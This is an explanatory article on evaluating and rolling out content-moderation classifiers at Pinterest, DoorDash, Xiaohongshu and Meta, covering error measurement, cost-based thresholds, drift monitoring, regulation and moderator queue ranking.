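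Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

In this formula, *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Two moderators who each marked one post in 1,000 at random would also agree about 99.8% of the time, so kappa in the example is about zero. Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign that a policy is ambiguous or that training has failed. It also compares moderators' labels with those of policy specialists, because moderators can agree with each other and all be wrong. In that case they have probably misunderstood a rule, and collecting more labels from them won't help.

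Asking three people and taking the majority answer helps correct individual mistakes. On Pinterest's test set for adult content, this raised recall by 4.0 percentage points and precision by 2.5 over a single reviewer. It helps less when the reviewers share a bias, because the majority answer will tend to reflect that bias. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) reports that biases affected how crowd workers identified political content.

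A majority vote also hides how close the vote was. In the news comments that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people labelled each comment, and it counted as toxic if at least half said so. A comment with five votes out of ten counts the same as one with ten. But passing the ten-vote comment is a clearer mistake than passing the five-vote one, so a company could reasonably report its errors on disputed posts separately.

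Policy changes cause a related problem, since a post that was allowed in May can break the rules in June. When Pinterest changes a policy, its specialists relabel the same test set under the new wording, so the company can count how many labels changed. If a policy changes during a shadow run, staff need to relabel the earlier sample under the new policy before comparing it with the later one. Otherwise they may mistake the effect of the policy change for a change in the classifier's performance.

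### Labels from another model

Pinterest now uses a large language model for most of its prevalence labelling. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review, which makes daily measurement affordable. Before using a model for a given policy, Pinterest checks the model's results against the majority answer of three human reviewers.

The language model's false positives matter most when violations are rare. Suppose that the model labels all 986,050 unflagged posts in the example, recognising 90% of the violations and wrongly marking only 0.1% of the harmless posts. It would mark 900 real violations and 985 harmless posts as violations that the classifier missed. The classifier's recall would then appear to be 68% when it is really 80%.

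A standard correction can recover the true share of violations from the measured share *m*, if the company knows the labelling model's recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

true share = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*f* is hard to measure precisely. If people check the language model's labels on 10,000 harmless posts, they will find about ten mistakes, give or take six. With that margin, the formula gives the number of misses to within about 680 in either direction, compared with about 735 when people labelled 7,000 random posts without the language model.

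People could do far less work by checking only the 1,885 posts that the model marks. This would remove the model's false positives and leave 900 confirmed misses. The company would still need to know how many violations the model overlooked, and the 90% may not apply here, because the classifier has already missed these posts and the language model may be more likely to miss them too. If the model recognised only half of the violations, people would confirm 500 misses and the classifier's recall would appear to be 89%. The risk is greatest when the company has trained the classifier on labels from the same language model, since the two will then miss many of the same violations.

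Errors that fall mainly on one language or group are also harder to correct than errors scattered at random. *Evaluation in Online Safety*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a check of which kind of error two widely used hate speech classifiers made. Inaccurate classification can create an apparent trend in hate speech or hide a real one.

Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to track its labelling model's errors. It also treats sudden increases in measured prevalence with suspicion, because false positives inflate the figure for rare violations. When an increase triggers an alert, the system relabels the same posts, and specialists check the ones that contributed most to it before the company accepts that the increase is real.

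## From silent running to enforcement

Once a company knows roughly how often a classifier is wrong, it can decide what the classifier is allowed to do to users, and it can allow more over time.

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, gradually gave its moderation software more power. Customers and couriers exchange about 4 million chat messages a day through its app. In the talk *SafeChat*, DoorDash engineer Pereira said the company spent a couple of months running messages through an outside moderation service only to study the results. A small single-digit percentage were unsafe. Her team used the data to train a small classifier that clears obviously harmless messages, and a large language model scores the rest, less than 10% of the total. The software masks swear words, blocks insults, and for threats also offers the recipient a free cancellation. In the worst cases, it cancels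 the order.

Incidents of verbal abuse fell by roughly half after the launch. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over that time could account for part of the drop.

DoorDash staff can also replay old content through a new set of checks and mark each result right or wrong. They usually stop at about 1,000 examples, because people who labelled more became careless. If 3% of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 30 unsafe ones, so a measured recall of 80% could be off by 14 percentage points either way. A test of that size can expose a bad prompt, but it is weak evidence for letting software block messages on its own.

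### What each step adds

Companies divide the process differently, but a cautious one might go through these steps:

| Step | What the company learns | Evidence to look for before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on labelled examples | Whether the classifier recognises violations at all | Better results than the existing classifier on posts outside its training data |
| Replay of stored traffic | How many posts it would have flagged | A volume moderators could handle, with no unexplained excess in any language |
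| Shadow run | How it copes with live traffic | Precision and recall within preset limits, measured on random samples |
| Moderators only | Whether people agree with its flags | Enough confirmed flags to justify the moderators' time |
| Enforcement for a small share of users | How people react | Less harm than in a comparison group, without more successful appeals |
| Reversible actions for everyone | Whether the results hold at full scale | High precision near the removal threshold in each language |
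| Automatic removal | Whether the classifier stays accurate | Regular audits, with the previous version ready to take over |

When only moderators see the flags, a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of their time, and a user loses a post only if the moderator makes the same mistake. Once the classifier acts alone, its mistakes affect users directly. The company can limit the damage by enforcing for, say, 1% of users and comparing them with another 1% for whom the classifier only records scores.

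The company should randomly assign users, rather than individual posts, to the two groups. Someone who loses a post may reword it, post less or leave, and that reaction would affect both groups if the person's posts were split between them. Keeping each user in one group lets staff compare how often people see violations, appeal, or post the same thing again. For the worst material, such as images of child abuse, the company can't decently leave posts up for the sake of a comparison.

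A small trial also gives little information about languages with few posts. On the example platform, 1% of traffic contains about 700 violations in two weeks, and a language with 1% of the posts would account for about seven of them.

Good overall results can hide a failure in one language. Suppose that 95% of automatic removals are in English, with a precision of 92%, and 5% are in Swahili, with a precision of 50%. Overall precision is then about 90%, although half of the Swahili removals are wrong. To measure a precision of around 90% to within three points, staff need about 384 labelled removals. Doing that for each of 80 languages takes nearly 31,000 labels for a single policy. A company that can't label that many could let the classifier remove posts only in the languages it has tested, and send the posts it flags in other languages to moderators.

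User groups need the same check, though a platform often doesn't know its users' religion or ethnicity. Staff can instead test particular kinds of post, such as those that quote a slur to condemn it. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its accounts more than his opponent's. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. An average error rate for Brazil could not have shown whether the errors affected one candidate more than the other.

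Reversible actions include reducing a post's reach, putting a warning over it and suspending an account temporarily. They are safer than permanent ones, but reversing them doesn't restore the lost time. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. Organisers said the account was gone for about 90 minutes and that its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. Meta eventually blamed network security software that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. The case is therefore not evidence about Meta's content classifiers, but it shows how much harm a short suspension can do at the wrong moment.

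### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, C_fp the cost of removing a harmless post and C_fn the cost of missing a violation. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, because removal is a mistake only if the post is harmless. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Removal is cheaper when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

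If a wrongful removal is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms.

Now suppose that a moderator can review the post at a cost of 0.3 and always decides correctly. Review is cheaper than leaving the post up when *p* is above 0.3. It is cheaper than removal when 9 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.3, which means that *p* is below about 0.967. A few examples show the expected costs:

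| Probability of violation | Leave up | Review | Remove | Cheapest choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 7.20 | Leave up |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.60 | Review |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.72 | Review |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Remove |

So when accurate moderators are available, the threshold for automatic removal rises from 0.9 to 0.967. If review cost more than 0.9, it would never be the cheapest choice.

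Moderators make mistakes, which narrows the range of *p* in which review is worthwhile. If they miss 10% of violations and wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts, the expected loss from review becomes 0.3 + 0.1*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*). Review is then worthwhile only when *p* is between about 0.56 and 0.95.

If review is instant and accurate, severity changes only the lower limit. Suppose that missing a death threat carries a loss of 50. The lower limit drops from 0.3 to 0.006, so moderators should see far more possible threats. The upper limit stays at 0.967 because it depends only on the losses from review and wrongful removal, so the software should not remove more posts automatically. But if review is slow and half of the harm happens while the post waits for a moderator, removal becomes better than review at a probability of only about 0.26. In practice the company could hide the post until someone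 has looked at it, which harms an innocent user much less than permanent removal.

A company has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is, because it can't work this out from its logs. If it only requires a certain precision, it is making the same judgement less openly.

The formula also applies to each post, while precision is an average over all the posts above a threshold. Suppose that a classifier removes 1,000 posts, of which 800 each have a 97% chance of being violations and 200 each have a 62% chance. Its overall precision is 90%, which seems to meet the standard. But the 200 weaker removals include 76 harmless posts, which count as 684 units of harm, and prevent only 124 violations, which count as 124. The company would do better to leave those 200 posts up or have people review them. Staff should therefore check precision just above the threshold as well as overall.

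### Acting only on the confident cases

*SIRF* (Wu, Lin et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. An older model marks accounts as risky and restricts how far their posts spread. SIRF, a language model trained on about a hundred of the platform's policies, then reassesses those accounts. If it is very confident that an account breaks the rules, the system escalates the case automatically. If it is very confident that the account is harmless, the system lifts the restriction. All other marked accounts stay restricted.

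The system automatically escalates about 10% of the accounts that the older model marks. The number of harmless accounts it releases equals about 20% of the older model's false positives. Uncertain accounts don't necessarily get human review, so someone the older model restricted by mistake may stay restricted if SIRF classifies their account as uncertain.

Wu and colleagues tested SIRF on 1,000 accounts. With the threshold set so that at least 95% of the accounts it flagged were risky, SIRF caught 71.3% of the risky accounts, compared with 56.2% for the same base model without the extra training on policies. SIRF's overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 83.5% against 84.0%, so a company that chose by accuracy would have picked the less useful model.

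However, 596 of the 1,000 test accounts were risky. At the 95% threshold, SIRF wrongly marked about 22 of the other 404 (5.5%) as risky. On traffic where only 0.5% of items break the rules, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6%. SIRF depends on the older model to filter the traffic first. The labels came from the platform's own enforcement outcomes, and people rechecked only a random sample of them, so some of the older system's mistakes may have counted as correct answers.

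SIRF's scores are also not probabilities. The extra training made the model more overconfident, so a company can't set its threshold at 0.9 and assume the cost formula applies. Wu and colleagues needed only a good ranking. They chose each threshold by measuring precision above it, and fit new thresholds for every model.

For a related task, unfreezing accounts, Xiaohongshu randomly split users between the original policy and one in which SIRF could release accounts. Wu and colleagues report about 70% fewer wrongful penalties, and weekly activity was higher in the SIRF group by a high-single-digit to low-double-digit percentage. The higher activity is good evidence that SIRF released people who wanted to use the platform, but these could include scammers, who also become more active when their accounts are unfrozen. The paper gives no absolute numbers or confidence intervals for the experiment.

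### Why monitoring continues after release

A classifier that passes every test can still get worse through drift, which is a change in the content or the policy that makes its earlier error rates out of date. For example, scammers find new wording, or football fans add words to a chant that the classifier associates with violence.

The flag rate is the easiest thing to watch, but the most dangerous changes may not show up in it. If a new scam adds 2,000 violations a day to the example platform and the classifier catches only 100 of them, the number of daily flags rises from 13,950 to 14,050, a change small enough to be chance. Precision stays at about 29%, but recall falls from 80% to 59% because the classifier now misses 2,900 violations a day instead of 1,000.

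Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to detect such misses without waiting for human labels. They take a safety classifier for chatbots and train small models on its internal numbers to estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong. One small model handles exchanges the classifier passed, and another those it blocked. If the number of probable mistakes rises for long enough, an alarm goes off.

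They tested the alarm with ten simulated attack campaigns, each using a category of harm that they had left out of the small models' training. It detected all ten in every run, typically when the campaign made up 11.5% of traffic. On a platform with a million posts a day, that would be 115,000 posts, whereas all the violations in the example total only 5,000. The method may work at lower levels, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would detect a small campaign. It also misses changes that leave the estimated mistakes unchanged.

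When the alarm goes off, people label some recent items and engineers update the small models. Sandoval and Topcu accept a repair only if, on items not used in the update, the repaired system catches nearly as many violations as before the drift and wrongly blocks almost no additional harmless content. With a limited labelling budget, repairs met this standard in 79 of 100 cases. The other cases required retraining the classifier itself.

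Human labels can drift too. Meta reports that measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. It attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected their labels. A company that saw only the new figure might have blamed its classifier.

Audits also need to be frequent enough to catch short failures. In the same quarter, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. If false positives double for three days, the total for the quarter rises by only about 3%. Daily samples or a sudden rise in successful appeals would reveal the problem much sooner.

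To roll back quickly, a company needs to keep the previous classifier running and decide in advance what would make it switch back. It also has to record which version took each action. Otherwise staff can stop the mistakes but can't easily find and restore the posts that the faulty version removed. The company shouldn't rely on appeals to find those posts, because many users won't bother to appeal.

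A replacement model needs new tests even if it does the same job. DoorDash's small classifier is in its ninth version, and the eighth version's error rates don't apply to it.

### Meta's move to large language models

Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years, once it had seen them "consistently perform better than our current methods". The company would also use fewer outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools are built on large language models.

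Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only after the technology consistently outperforms existing systems in all its tests. People will still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and handle reports to the police.

Meta said early tests had gone well. One system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, while lowering the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught.

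Meta doesn't define the rate of mistakes, so the solicitation result could mean that the system wrongly removed fewer posts than reviewers did, or more. Suppose that reviewers found 100 violations and wrongly removed 20 harmless posts. If the rate is the share of removals that are wrong, a system that found 200 violations with a 60% lower rate would wrongly remove about 14 posts. If the rate is the share of harmless posts that are wrongly removed, a system with a 60% lower rate that checked ten times as many posts would wrongly remove 80.

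The change then went much faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% replacement to 2025, but Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a summary of the same report, dates it to 2026. The later date fits Wallace's account better.

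Replacing half of review requests also doesn't mean automating half of removals. If most of the replaced requests concern posts that a model clears as harmless, as Meta's models already did, the main risk is that violations stay up. If the models now decide which posts to remove, the risk is wrongful removal.

By June, Meta was citing a broader result, that its language models on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. The figures came from what Ekonomichna Pravda calls preliminary tests since March, and Meta repeated them in November. As Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out, the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and nobody outside the company has verified the results.

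These omissions matter because an average can improve while some users get worse treatment. If 80% of human moderators' mistakes are in English, and the models make 20% fewer mistakes in English but 15% more in other languages, total mistakes fall by 13%. Meta promised in March to wait for better results in all of its tests, and a single average can't show whether it did.

An improvement of 13% is also modest if the models make more decisions than people did. If the figure is for mistakes per decision, 15% more decisions would leave the total number of mistakes about the same.

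It also matters who judged the mistakes. If Meta's most experienced reviewers set the right answers and the models were compared with ordinary contractors, the models may have beaten less experienced people without matching the experts. Meta also hasn't said which model the 13% describes. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. A result for Gemini would not transfer to Muse Spark.

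Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that its models removed or hid harmless posts, and that it lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected these claims. On 25 November, the Guardian published further criticism from staff. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and models that struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. They also said that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

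Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures, called claims of political bias baseless and pointed out that users can appeal. That doesn't answer the complaint about languages other than English. Results broken down by language could confirm or refute that complaint.

Outside evidence is no better for measuring errors. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. People chose whether to report these cases, so greater publicity could have raised the number. The records also don't establish that every decision was wrong or that AI made it. They are more useful as evidence about appeals. Across all the platforms it tracks, the group found a documented response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal. If many appeals go unanswered, a low number of successful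 appeals is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to disclose some of this missing information. Article 15 requires them to report their error rates and safeguards. Article 42 makes the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy. These two articles also don't require a company to publish the tests it ran before release, so Meta can comply without explaining how it arrived at 13%.

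Complaints have stronger protection under Article 20, which requires platforms to decide them under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article does not specify how much time a person must spend on each complaint. It goes further than Meta's announcements in March, which promise that people will decide appeals over disabled accounts but make no such promise about appeals over single posts.

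In the UK, Ofcom recommends detection technology in codes of practice, which companies can follow to meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, published in May, recommends that certain services use hash matching, which finds copies of known images. Its *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use proactive technology to detect images of child sexual abuse.

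On 8 May 2026, Ofcom also sent the government its advice on minimum standards of accuracy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued advice to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). The standards are for accrediting tools that Ofcom can order a service to use to detect terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. They would not cover a classifier that a platform chooses to run against, say, hate speech or adult nudity.

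## How scores decide what moderators see first

In Facebook's early years, moderators relied mainly on user reports and handled them "more or less chronologically", according to The Verge, as quoted by Social Media Today.

In August 2020, Facebook directors King and Gotimer explained in *How We Review Content* that software now ranked both posts reported by users and posts found by classifiers, based on virality, severity of harm and likelihood of violation. They acknowledged that moderators would be less likely to review reports of milder violations that few people were seeing, and would spend more time on appeals and on checking the automated systems.

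By November, Facebook was combining reported and detected posts into a single collection, according to VentureBeat, and software removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. Moderators therefore needed to watch a video only once, even if 500 people reported it. Until then, Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* explains, the company had used AI mainly to flag and remove blatant violations. Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, told reporters that the company was "prioritising real-world imminent harm above all", according to NDTV. A formula that combines three factors doesn't quite put harm above all, because enough views can outweigh a good deal of harm.

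An advantage of reviewing posts in order of arrival is that, with enough moderators, every report is eventually reviewed. In a ranked queue, new posts can keep being placed ahead of an old one.

Meta's public statement on prioritisation, last updated in November 2024, still lists the same three factors. It defines severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline, and virality as how quickly people are sharing it. Meta says it abandoned the old system because moderators spent too much time on reports of mild violations or harmless posts, and because many of their decisions were of little use for training classifiers. Meta's decision in January 2025 to rely more on user reports affects which posts enter the queue, but the published ranking factors have not changed.

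### One number for each post

The statement doesn't explain how Meta weighs a mild violation with a million views against a severe one with a hundred. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give a much more detailed account of a system that Meta had put into use. At the end of 2021, about 15,000 moderators were reviewing over 2 million items a day, or roughly 130 each. For each item, the system estimates what Meta calls its integrity value:

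value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each kind of violation, and harmless posts have a severity of zero. The constant gives some weight to posts that hardly anyone will see.

Facebook tried two simpler designs before this one. At first, each policy had its own classifier and a fixed share of moderators' time, so the company couldn't respond well when one kind of violation suddenly increased. It then used a single general model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), to rank everything. WPIE was more accurate overall than the specialised classifiers but less precise on particular violations, and it was slow to pick up new kinds of violation. The 2022 system brings the specialised classifiers back and puts their scores on a common scale.

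A score of 0.8 from one of these classifiers may mean much less than 0.5 from another. To compare them, the system uses what moderators decided about earlier posts with similar scores. For each classifier and each range of scores, it computes a multiplier:

*β* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

Here *x* is the classifier's score for an earlier post and *y* is the severity a moderator found. The predicted severity of a new post with score *x* is *βx*.

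Suppose the hate speech classifier scored ten earlier posts 0.8 each, and moderators confirmed six of them as violations with a severity of 10. Then Σ*xy* is 48 and Σ*x*² is 6.4, so *β* is 7.5 and the next post scored 0.8 has a predicted severity of 6. Suppose also that the self-harm classifier scored ten posts 0.5 each, and four were violations with a severity of 50. Its *β* is 40, and the next post scored 0.5 has a predicted severity of 20. The self-harm post therefore counts as more severe despite its lower score.

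Avadhanula and colleagues call this step calibration, but it produces an average severity rather than a probability. Because harmless posts count as zero, the prediction already includes the probability of a violation. A 60% chance of a violation with severity 10 gives 6, and a 40% chance of one with severity 50 gives 20. Multiplying the prediction by the probability would count it twice.

When several classifiers score the same post, the system ranks it by the highest predicted severity. Staff can then see which classifier sent a post to the top, which helps when the queue suddenly fills with one kind of post. But a classifier that overestimates severity can push harmless posts ahead of everything else, even if all the other classifiers give them low scores.

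### Three posts in different orders

Take three posts that are waiting for a moderator. A spam post has a 90% chance of being a violation, a severity of 1 and 100,000 predicted views. A threat of self-harm has a 40% chance, a severity of 50 and 200 predicted views. A hateful post has a 60% chance, a severity of 10 and 20,000 predicted views. With a constant of 5,000, their values are:

- spam: (100,000 + 5,000) × 0.9 × 1 = 94,500
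- self-harm threat: (200 + 5,000) × 0.4 × 50 = 104,000
- hate speech: (20,000 + 5,000) × 0.6 × 10 = 150,000

Moderators would see the hateful post first, then the threat, then the spam. Other rules give other orders:

| Ranking rule | Spam | Self-harm threat | Hate speech | Reviewed first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Spam |
| Likelihood × views | 90,000 | 80 | 12,000 | Spam |
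| Meta's formula, constant 0 | 90,000 | 4,000 | 120,000 | Hate speech |
| Meta's formula, constant 5,000 | 94,500 | 104,000 | 150,000 | Hate speech |
| Meta's formula, constant 10,000 | 99,000 | 204,000 | 180,000 | Self-harm threat |

With the constant at zero, the threat falls to last place because so few people will see it. It overtakes the spam once the constant exceeds about 4,500, and the hateful post once the constant exceeds about 8,300. Keeping the constant at 5,000 but raising the severity of self-harm from 50 to 73 would also put the threat first.

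Meta chooses these weights. The company can learn from moderators' decisions how often a self-harm flag is correct, but not how many views of a spam post are as bad as one person's threat to hurt themselves. Avadhanula and colleagues write that Meta tuned the constant to give enough priority to severe posts with small audiences. They don't publish its value or the severity assigned to any violation, so outsiders can't check whether imminent harm comes first.

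### What a post loses by waiting

Ranking by value works if moderators have time for one post and will never return to the others. In practice they will reach some of the others later, so the harm each post does in the meantime also matters.

Suppose two hateful posts each have a predicted severity of 6. Post A is getting 2,000 views an hour and will fade after ten hours. Post B is getting 500 an hour but will last for 80 hours. If a moderator can review one post now and the other in an hour, Post A should go first, even though Post B has more views to come (40,000 against 20,000). Leaving A for an hour adds 2,000 views, while leaving B adds only 500.

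In queueing theory, the *cμ* rule gives priority to the jobs with the highest product of *c*, the cost of keeping a job waiting, and *μ*, the speed at which workers can finish it. Following this rule, Meta's system gives priority to the items whose value is changing fastest. It predicts views with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely, as when people share a post and their friends share it again. The system can return to an item it passed over earlier if the item's audience grows or moderators become less busy.

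Ranking strictly by rate of change would put the self-harm threat near the bottom of the queue again, because the constant is the same before and after each view and so doesn't affect how fast the value changes. If the threat gets ten views an hour, its value changes by 200 an hour, compared with 12,000 for post A. Avadhanula and colleagues give no formula for the rate and don't explain how the constant affects the final order. One solution would be to keep the most dangerous kinds of content in a separate queue with its own deadline.

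### Reviewing uncertain posts in order to learn

Meta's system learns a post's severity only when a moderator reviews it. Suppose a new classifier is good, but the first ten posts it flags happen to be harmless. The system will rank its later flags low, moderators won't reach them, and nobody will discover that the classifier is good. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the ranking determines which labels the company gets.

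Statisticians call such a situation a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and learns the payout only of the machines he plays. Meta's solution is to rank each post by an upper confidence bound, which is the highest severity it could plausibly have given the evidence so far. The system adds a bonus *u* to each multiplier *β*:

*u* = *σ* × √(ln(1/*δ*) / Σ*x*²)

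Here, *σ* is the typical gap between the predicted severity and the severity moderators found, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the true multiplier is even higher. The sum Σ*x*² grows with every post moderators review, so the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

The ten self-harm posts described earlier give a *σ* of about 24.5. With *δ* at 5%, the bonus is about 27, which raises the new threat's predicted severity from 20 to 33 and its value from 104,000 to about 174,000. The threat then moves ahead of the hateful post if the hate speech classifier has a long record and hardly any bonus. After 1,000 reviewed posts with the same share of violations, the bonus falls to 2.7 and the threat's value to about 111,000, which puts it back in second place.

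The system updates these figures every five minutes. It gives a moderator's decision less weight as the content in question gets older, and eventually drops the decision. So if moderators stop seeing a classifier's flags, the system has less evidence about it, its bonus grows, and its flags move up the queue until someone checks them again.

Avadhanula and colleagues describe how, after the final of the European football championship in 2021, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Retraining the existing classifiers would have taken too long, so staff wrote a rule that flagged posts with both the emojis and talk of football, and combined it with software that judged the tone. The bandit system could learn from moderators' decisions how reliable the new rule was, and lower its weight once the abuse died down.

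Learning in this way means that moderators spend some of their time on posts that are probably harmless. It also helps only with posts that some classifier scores above zero, because zero multiplied by a larger number is still zero.

### The test of August 2021

Meta first tried the system in a simulator built on 30 days of past data, and used the results to choose settings such as *δ*. It then ran a live comparison with WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021. Moderators reviewed 1,184,526 items in WPIE's order and 963,908 in the new system's order. For the same amount of moderator time, the new system achieved 13% more integrity value (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 25.2%).

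That is fairly good evidence of some improvement, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to a quarter. Avadhanula and colleagues don't explain why the new system's group has 19% fewer items. Meta may have assigned that group fewer moderators, or the new ranking may favour items that take longer to review.

The test covered many markets, including Indonesian, Turkish, German and Hindi. Meta removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway because of "world events". There may have been good reasons for this, but the result provides no evidence about how the system performs in a sudden crisis, when adapting every five minutes ought to be most useful.

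A larger limitation is that Meta measured success by its own definition of value. Moderators' decisions supplied the severities, so the new system couldn't score well by sending them harmless posts. But Meta set the weights and the constant, and predicted the views. If the new ranking led a moderator to a confirmed hateful post instead of a confirmed self-harm threat, the value would drop slightly, from 260,000 to 250,000, with the constant at 5,000, but rise from 10,000 to 200,000 with the constant at zero.

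Avadhanula and colleagues also estimate that WPIE would need about 780,000 more hours of moderators' time a year to achieve the same value. At 2,000 hours per person, that is 390 full-time moderators, or 2.6% of 15,000. This is surprisingly few, because extra moderators would work further down the queue, where items are worth less, so a 13% gain should take more than 13% more hours. The estimate therefore probably covers only part of Meta's review work.

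### Simulating the queue

A live test of a ranking is hard to keep unbiased because the same moderator often works on several queues. If a new ranking keeps moderators busy with one group of posts, the other group waits longer, and the new ranking looks better than it is. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to avoid this problem.

QUEST replays past items with their arrival times, their growing view counts and the time moderators took to review them. It also includes moderators' schedules and skills, such as the languages they read. Whenever a simulated moderator becomes free, the program gives them the highest-priority item in the queues they can work on. It then records how long items waited and how much harm the reviews prevented relative to the time they took.

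Small changes in workload can greatly affect how long decisions take. Facebook considered moving a queue from moderators in India and the Philippines to moderators in Texas. In a simulation of the move, the share of moderators' time spent on reviews rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. Moderators had so little spare time that they had few chances to clear the backlog after a busy spell.

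QUEST can also show what a particular weight does before anyone has to live with it. For reports that need a quick answer, Makhijani and colleagues tested this formula:

priority = *p* + *α* × waiting credit

Here *p* is the predicted probability that an item will need escalation, and the waiting credit grows with the time since the item joined the queue. If the credit grows by 1 per day and *α* is 0.1, an item with a 20% chance of escalation must wait six days to match the priority of a new item with an 80% chance. With *α* at 0.5, it takes a little over a day. In the simulations, fewer items missed their deadline when *α* was higher, but items that needed escalation waited longer.

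A different formula selects widely seen posts for people to check. If a post is probably about civic matters, health or COVID-19, the formula multiplies its predicted views by that probability and by a weight. At a weight of 4, a post that is 90% likely to be about health ranks level with an ordinary post that has 3.6 times as many predicted views. Makhijani and colleagues found that this weight achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with only a modest drop in coverage of popular posts overall.

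A company also has to divide moderators between queues. If they always review the most important queue first, the others may get little or no review time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated three groups of queues, A, B and C, in which A and C contained most of the valuable items. Under one plan, moderators worked strictly in the order A, B, C. Under the other, they spent 60% of their time on A and C together and 40% on B. When moderators were scarce, the strict order prevented more harm because nearly all the time went to A. With more moderators, the 60:40 split did better because the strict order put B's less valuable items ahead of C's. The best rule therefore depends on how many moderators are working, which changes during the day.

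The selective labels problem also affects the simulator, especially when a new ranking places items near the top that the old one ranked low. The published graphs do not show the actual quantities, so outsiders can see the direction of each trade-off but not its size.

### Deciding what joins the queue

The earlier cost calculation for automatic removal gave each human review a fixed cost of 0.3. In a busy system the cost varies, because every post that joins the queue delays others. For this reason, Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, treat three of the software's decisions together: whether a new post stays up for now (classification), whether it joins the queue (admission), and which waiting post a moderator sees next (scheduling).

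Companies commonly send posts to human review when their estimated harm lies between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that an average can hide how much is at stake. Suppose a borderline advertisement is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good an hour. Whether the software keeps or removes it, it loses 0.5 units an hour on average. Suppose also that some war footage has a 20% chance of being propaganda that does 20 units of harm an hour and an 80% chance of being news that does 10 units of good. The footage is worth keeping on average, but keeping it still loses 4 units an hour on average because it may be propaganda. Fixed thresholds would send the advertisement to a moderator and not the footage, although reviewing the footage prevents eight times as much loss.

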